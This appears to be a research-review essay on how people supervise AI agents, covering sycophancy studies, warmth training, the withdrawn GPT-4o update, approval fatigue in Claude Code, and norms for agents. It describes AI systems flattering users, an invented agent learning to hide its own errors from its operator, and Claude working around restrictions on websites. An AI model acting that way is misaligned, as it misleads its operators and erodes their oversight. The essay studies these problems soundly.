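The third step seems obvious. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with an assistant whose answers contained planted misinformation. The researchers recorded mouse and keyboard activity and measured how much the misinformation influenced people's final answers. They contrast a user who skims a reply and pastes it whole with one who reads it through and copies only the relevant parts.

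But looking things up doesn't always help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly, perhaps because websites disagree on the questions they were asked. The coast operator may likewise learn nothing from looking again at the same blurred photograph, but might learn something from a pass from another angle.

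Nobody seems to have shown all three steps in one experiment. Higher trust may not be a necessary step. People accepted flawed recommendations more often from the assistant that first asked about their preferences, but their general trust did not rise, so a trust questionnaire would not detect such a problem.

### Does training for warmth make an agent less accurate?

Yazan and colleagues changed only the style of the answers and kept the content the same. A developer who trains a model to be warm can't be sure that only the style will change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what else this training changes.

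They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make each one sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two Llama models, one Mistral, one Qwen, and GPT-4o. They asked the original and the warm models the same questions.

| Test | What it covers | Average rise in wrong answers after warmth training |
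|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points overall. The larger range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, better describes what can happen in bad cases than the typical increase.

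The gap widened when the user's message was emotional or mistaken, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. For example, a warm model might agree with a sad user that the Earth is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives a subtler example. Most models will say the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

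Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and one did somewhat better. Except for the smallest Llama, the warm models also kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not have noticed a problem.

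These results warrant caution, partly because the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some training examples may have softened the facts as well as the tone. The five models also date from 2024, and large developers use more elaborate training. Telling a model in its prompt to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm, though errors still rose by up to 14 points for Qwen when users stated false beliefs.

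A less accurate agent and a less careful operator are worse together than either alone. Suppose the coast agent gets 10 of 100 labels wrong and the operator catches 80% of the errors, which leaves 2. If warmth training raises the errors to 17 and she is as careful as before, about 3 remain. If she also relaxes and catches only 60%, about 7 remain. (Only the increase of 7 errors reflects the experiment.)

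### What does an agreeable agent do to judgement?

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user instead of being accurate. It matters for supervision because an operator sometimes uses the agent to check her own thinking, and a sycophantic agent can't be relied on to point out her mistakes.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 24 students to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Before using a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong. One chatbot supported their mistaken ideas, and the other corrected them. Each student used one chatbot for the first program and the other for the second.

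Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots a similar share of misguided questions and followed their advice about equally often. One said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". They did worse with the sycophantic chatbot because its advice was worse, not because it made them less careful.

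The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. An experienced engineer might well notice more, and real assistants are seldom so consistently bad. The correcting chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because another model with access to the solutions identified which of the student's ideas were wrong.

Sycophancy can also affect judgements about people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise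 or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. In another experiment, they separated agreement from friendliness, which few studies do. They asked 804 people to imagine a quarrel and gave them a reply that either approved or disapproved, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Approval changed people's judgement of the quarrel, but tone had no detectable effect on it.

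An operator who has ordered a search too far north should therefore worry more about an agent that calls the order excellent than about one that jokes with her. The joking agent may also point out that the current runs south.

A sycophantic agent can still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment across a broad set of decisions. The standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's decisions less extreme on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect. This is reassuring about using AI for advice, but a designer who has already decided to build an agent needs to compare it with a version without the sycophancy.

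### How does an agent learn to please?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

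The update had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it can't say how much each change contributed. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to learn about its operator.

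Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the model based on those results and later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's written rules for its models, which have a section against sycophancy.

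The case shows that a well-resourced developer can train and test a model on approval and miss what has gone wrong. We can't tell from it how many people made worse decisions because of the update.

An agent that learns its operator's norms from her reactions faces the same danger on a smaller scale. Suppose the coast agent sometimes realises after a flight that it has mislabelled something. If it reports the error, the operator has to search that strip again. She is tired and annoyed, and her reaction costs the agent 1 point on average. If it says nothing, she gives it 1 point for a smooth flight, unless she discovers the error herself, in which case it loses 10. If she discovers a share *d* of the hidden errors, silence earns on average

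(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × 10 = 1 − 11*d*

In this example, which uses invented scores, if the operator discovers 5% of hidden errors, silence earns the agent 0.45 points and an honest report loses it 1. The agent learns to keep quiet without being told to hide anything or needing any wish to deceive her. Reporting scores better only if she finds more than about 18% of hidden errors.

The problem also reinforces itself. As the reports stop, the agent seems to be improving, so she trusts it more and checks less. She then discovers fewer hidden errors, which increases the agent's incentive to stay silent.

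The agent has learned her preference, but her unit expects crews to report errors. A designer could give a confirmed error report the same point as a smooth flight, so that staying silent never earns more than reporting an error. A safer choice is to make error reports a fixed policy, like the warning about a lost position signal. The agent could still learn *when* to report a minor error, for instance after she has landed.

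Fixed policies cover only errors that the agent has recognised. If the operator's approval also shapes how the agent labels objects in the first place, it may learn to label an object as a boat whenever she hopes it is one. Detecting this requires comparing the agent's labels with the truth, as in the test with planted errors, without relying on her ratings.

### Do operators get attached to robots?

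A supervisor must also be willing to lose the machine. A bomb-disposal robot is useful largely because it can go where a person might die, and a team that is fond of its robot might hold it back.

*How to Cooperate with Intelligent Machines* (Lamballais Tessensohn, van der Vecht and Eikelboom, 2018) says that some bomb-disposal teams have become so attached to their robots that they hesitate to send them on dangerous tasks. It gives this as an example of the psychological effects of working with machines. All three authors worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that advises the armed forces.

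There is little evidence for this claim. Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues make it in one sentence of a conference paper, citing a 2018 publication and giving no data. They don't say how many teams hesitated, how often, or whether anyone was harmed as a result. A team might also hold back a robot because it is expensive and the team may have no spare. To separate affection from these practical reasons, researchers could compare how readily teams risk a familiar robot and an identical replacement.

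If attachment does affect decisions, the problem would differ from overreliance. A coast operator who is attached to an aircraft might check every label and still hesitate to send it, damaged, into a storm to look for survivors. She might also delay reporting a fault if she expected the engineers to scrap the aircraft. Attachment may not depend on a displayed personality, since people can grow fond of an old car. Leaving out jokes might therefore do little to prevent it, and providing a spare robot might help much more.

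### Can an agent be friendly and still disagree?

Supporters of social agents can answer that sycophancy violates the norms for a subordinate, since those norms can require disagreement. Airlines train junior pilots to speak up when a captain makes a mistake, and an agent that had properly learned cockpit norms would do the same. Ju and Aral also suspected that too little pushback explained their worst pairings of people and agents.

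Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people react to an agent that keeps its position when they disagree. They used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The first had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and change its mind only for new evidence or a good reason. The second had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions that made one mildly sycophantic and the other strongly sycophantic.

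| Instructions | Correct answers after repeated pressure from a user | Quarrels in which the model told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% |
| None | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% |

Without any pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions changed how easily the model gave in, not what it knew.

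In the first of two experiments, 200 people discussed topics such as a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model (3.7 against 4.3 out of 5). The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary model. In the second experiment, 198 people used the model's comments to revise two emails. People wrote longer additions with the accuracy-first version than with the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better.

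This is discouraging for anyone who hopes operators will welcome an honest agent. But Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked how the agent disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The topics also had no right answers, so an agent that pushed back had little chance to prove useful. The model was more accurate under pressure in the tests, but the experiments didn't measure whether it saved anyone from a mistake.

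Bo and colleagues' students, by contrast, rated the chatbot that corrected them as highly as the one that flattered them. Their task had right answers, and the chatbot corrected them gently. One of its replies praised the idea before addressing the misconceptions. Twenty-four students are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that a friendly agent can correct people without losing their goodwill.

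The correcting chatbot objected only when the student was wrong, unlike the contrarian agents in the three-person groups. It could do this because it had reliable information about the student's mistakes. An agent on the coast would need equally reliable information, such as a chart of the current, to do the same.

In ITPro's *Does your AI need a psychologist?*, Pedro Varela, head of AI at the consultancy Slalom, recommends separating "flexibility in expression from stability in standards". An agent might be brief with an expert and patient with a beginner, but tell both when their plan is unsafe. This is harder than it sounds. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried to make models sound warmer, the models' standards also fell. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but haven't tested this.

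Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose something similar. They pair messages from disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so the model sees examples of warmth towards people who are difficult to please. They are concerned with a different side effect of warmth training, which they report makes it easier for users to trick a model into producing harmful content. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such weakness when they tested whether their warm models still refused harmful requests, so this side effect may depend on how developers train the model.

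Social cues may also help an operator recover her trust after an agent makes a mistake. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. Whether this helps the operator depends on how accurate the agent is. Suppose she gets 85 of 100 labels right on her own and, when she uses an agent, accepts whatever it says. An apology that persuades her to keep using the agent leads to 10 fewer mistakes per 100 labels than she would make alone if the agent is right 95% of the time, but 15 more if it is right 70% of the time.

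A charming apology could work equally well for both agents, but one that explained the error would be more useful. If the agent told her that glare on the east-facing camera had hidden the boat, she would know to doubt that camera's labels until the sun was higher.

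## Whose norms should the agent follow when people disagree?

A fixed policy on error reports keeps the operator's annoyance from influencing them, but only because somebody has decided that her unit's rule outranks her wishes. Agents often affect several people who want different things, including some who never instruct them.

Suppose one of the coast aircraft finds a drifting dinghy and needs to descend to 50 metres to see whether anyone is lying in it. The operator wants few interruptions, but her employer requires her to confirm every descent below 100 metres. A low aircraft could also injure the kayakers paddling nearby.

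To see what an agent tuned only to the operator would do, suppose that one descent in 100 will cause an accident unless somebody stops it (all the figures here are invented). In an accident, the kayakers lose 500 points, the employer 100 and the operator 20. If the agent asks first, the operator loses 1 point for the interruption but stops 90% of the dangerous descents.

| Average cost per descent | Agent asks first | Agent doesn't ask |
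|---|---|---|
| To the operator | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| To the employer | 0.1 | 1 |
| To the kayakers | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total | 1.62 | 6.2 |

An agent that learns only from the operator's reactions will stop asking if its requests irritate her. Her employer may not find out until there is an accident. The operator herself might not defend the result, because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. Her irritation at the twentieth request of the day is a poor guide to what she would choose if she thought about it.

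The totals in the bottom row make asking look clearly right, but they depend on someone's judgment about how many interruptions are as bad as one injury.

### Limits that learning can't change

The employer could make its rule a policy enforced by separate software, as in KAoS, so that the agent's learning can't change it. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish such policies from norms in *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*. Norms emerge gradually from people's habits, and an agent can choose whether to adopt them. A policy is set by someone with recognised authority and binds the agent even if it disagrees. Where possible, the software blocks a forbidden action instead of penalising the agent afterwards. The agent can adapt freely within the limits these policies set.

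On the coast, the software would hold the aircraft at 100 metres until the operator approved the descent. The agent could still learn how she prefers to be asked. For example, it might save up three objects that need a closer look and request all three descents when she finishes a camera run. That would satisfy the employer and give her most of the quiet she wants.

But the limit can do harm in situations its author didn't foresee. If the radio link fails while a swimmer is going under, the aircraft will stay at 100 metres because nobody can approve the descent. Feltovich and colleagues acknowledge that order can become too rigid, and that they had made only limited progress on adapting policies to circumstances. A policy also settles the dispute in favour of whoever has the authority to write it. The kayakers have no such authority, so this policy protects them only because the employer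 happened to think of people on the water.

### Norms as commitments between named parties

Another approach records who owes what to whom. In the scheme that Singh (2012) developed for systems that combine people and software, each norm names the party it binds and the party to whom that party owes it, as well as the conditions under which it applies. The coast might have these:

| Who is bound | To whom | When | To do what |
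|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Operator | She is aiming the camera | Hold routine messages |
| Agent | Employer | Before a descent below 100 metres | Get the operator's approval |
| Employer | Anyone on the water | Always | Keep aircraft clear of them |

The names help show who can waive a norm. The operator can invite the agent to interrupt her while she is aiming, because it owes the silence to her, but she can't waive the confirmation, which it owes to her employer. The record would also help after an accident. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, argue that people can't properly judge an outcome that looks unethical at first sight unless somebody is accountable for it.

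A list of commitments doesn't determine which one gives way when two collide. Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, gave each norm a fixed numerical priority and a penalty, and found that such norms could coordinate mixed teams of people and software in a computer game. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, had simulated agents add up everybody's interests instead. Their agents decide whether to answer phone calls for their users. If a colleague makes a casual call to someone who is in a meeting with one other person, the points are:

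| | Answer | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Person called | +0.5 | 0 |
| Caller | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other person in the meeting | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | +0.5 |

With equal weights, the agent ignores the call. But Ajmeri and colleagues also allow for selfish users, whose agents give other people less weight. If the agent gives the caller and the other person in the meeting less than half weight, it answers.

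As with that other person, how much the kayakers count depends on a number somebody else chose. The kayakers are worse off in one respect, because they may not even know that an agent is flying the aircraft, while people in a meeting can scowl at a ringing phone and the simulated agents learn from such reactions. Naming the kayakers in a table gives them no way to enforce what the table promises.

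### When may an agent break a norm?

None of this helps the swimmer who is drowning while the radio is down. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) argues that a responsible agent must sometimes break a norm, and uses court cases to work out when. It identifies five kinds of reason: one's own interests, a client's interests, personal values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself.

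The deviation should also pass three tests, which they adapt from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The *objective* test is whether the facts support the deviation, the *subjective* test concerns what the agent believed and intended, and the *practical* test is whether the deviation was justified given the whole social situation. Suppose a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision. This passes the first two tests if a collision was imminent and the car's software had detected it. It could still fail the third if the car risked several head-on crashes to avoid a scraped bumper.

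In one of their cases, a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock, so the man had not trespassed. By the same reasoning, the coast agent could descend without approval to reach the swimmer if doing so wouldn't endanger the kayakers.

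Singh and Singh also argue that the same deviation can be right or wrong depending on the reason for it. In their example, a volunteer who helps poor borrowers apply for mortgages overstates a client's income. If the volunteer lies to get the client a more expensive house, the lie may burden the client with too large a loan. If the volunteer lies to offset the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the lie could pass all three tests. Many banks and judges would call both lies fraud, so whether a lie passes depends heavily on who applies the tests.

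In a supervised system, the agent would have to apply them itself, in a hurry, and emergencies are rare. Suppose one descent in 1,000 is a real emergency. If the agent recognises every real emergency but also mistakes 1% of ordinary descents for emergencies, it will break the rule about 11 times in 1,000 descents, and 10 of those will be mistakes. An agent that has learned to avoid interrupting its operator may make even more of these mistakes, because it can act without asking in an emergency.

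Someone must also judge the deviation afterwards. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of deliberate violation, each of which needs a different response.

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | Penalty |
| Justified exception | A driverless taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | No penalty |
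| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that promote breastfeeding | Penalty, but the case counts as a reason to reconsider the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds, to show that its owner can afford the fines | Penalty, with no effect on the rule |

A speed camera would record the same thing for both taxis, so telling them apart depends on the reasons their software gives. In Ajmeri and colleagues' simulations, agents that revealed their circumstances after breaking a norm learned the norms better and received fewer penalties. But those agents always revealed their circumstances, and a language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so the coast agent's video of the swimmer would be better evidence than its explanation.

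The employer could reduce the risk by defining the exception narrowly. For example, the agent may descend without approval only if the radio has been down for 20 seconds, the heat camera shows someone in the water, and nobody else is within 200 metres. But then the agent is following a fixed policy again instead of reasoning about when to deviate, and the policy still depends on how well its author foresaw the situations the agent would face.

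### An agent that takes norms from several people

*Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) proposes a more flexible approach. A "socially adaptive electronic partner" belongs to one person, but other people in that person's life can add or change its norms while it is running, if they have the right to.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues give the example of software that alerts a parent when a child leaves an agreed area. One day the other parent comes home early and takes the child shopping. An alert would only cause worry, and software that had a record of the norm's purpose could work out that the child is safe with a trusted adult. Before adopting a new norm, the software would check whether it could follow both that norm and the existing ones, and warn people if it couldn't. The researchers suggest that the software might learn norms that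 make it easier to use, but that people may have to state the ones that affect safety. On the coast, the agent would learn when the operator likes to hear from it, and the employer would state the rule about descents.

It is hard to decide who should have the right to change which norms. If the operator can edit every norm, she can delete the confirmation rule when she is busy. If only the employer can, the agent adapts to diverse norms only as far as the employer allows. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues concede that changeable norms create more opportunities for abuse. They also cite experience with office assistants whose learning changed their behaviour from day to day, which could unsettle users even when the behaviour improved. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test a working partner, so it can't show whether people would manage such rights sensibly.

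### How AI developers rank instructions

A company whose model serves many deployers and users has to decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, combines a few fixed rules with many defaults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. Neither deployers nor users can override the fixed rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. The model also avoids abuse by default, but it should generally roast a user who asks for it.

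An agent's manner is mostly a default that users can change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a warm, empathetic style that people can adapt, and says the model should still give critical feedback when appropriate. In November 2025, ChatGPT let users choose from a menu of eight preset styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. The hard rules apply whichever style they choose.

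OpenAI also revises the defaults. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that a new default model used fewer unnecessary emoji and drew more on personal information, and that these changes could make people rely on it more. In August, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This section matters more to a supervisor than emoji do, because she has to know which of the agent's outputs to doubt.

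The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a similar order. Anthropic sets the outer limits. Deployers, which it calls "operators", can adjust Claude's behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further within what the deployer allows. A deployer may restrict what Claude does for users but may not make it work against their interests. For example, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

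If the employer on the coast builds its agent on either company's model, the employer's confirmation rule outranks the operator's wish for quiet. The kayakers give no instructions, so they have no place in the order of priority and depend on the general rules about avoiding harm.

A published ranking also describes what a developer intends, which may not be what the model does. Good manners don't guarantee that an agent will respect limits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

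### How closely do people supervise working agents?

The employer's rule is useful only if the operator thinks about what she is confirming. The best field data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users. A "turn" here is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

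| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less, letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but people who had used Claude Code 750 times within a few months of signing up were probably unusual from the start. An interruption also doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

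Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic can't tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

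Less supervision may be reasonable when an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

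Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this figure is little evidence on its own of how well users judge them. To test this, Anthropic had an outside company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

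Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped only 943.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most manual approvals with the automated check. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the announcement, agreed that people tire of confirming things, but pointed out that the check would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its security.

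In the invented kayaking example, asking first was clearly better because the operator stopped 90% of the dangerous descents. If she stopped only 13.6%, asking would lose an average of 6.36 points, slightly more than the 6.2 lost by not asking. She would have to stop at least 16% for her employer's rule to be worth the interruptions.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, though many may have wanted a different approach rather than spotted a danger. The employer could therefore change its rule so that the operator approves a map of likely descents before each flight. Separate software would then block any descent if the heat camera showed people below. The operator would get one request instead of twenty, and the kayakers' safety would no longer depend on how carefully she read the twentieth. The agent would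 still have to interrupt her if a dinghy drifted outside the approved area.
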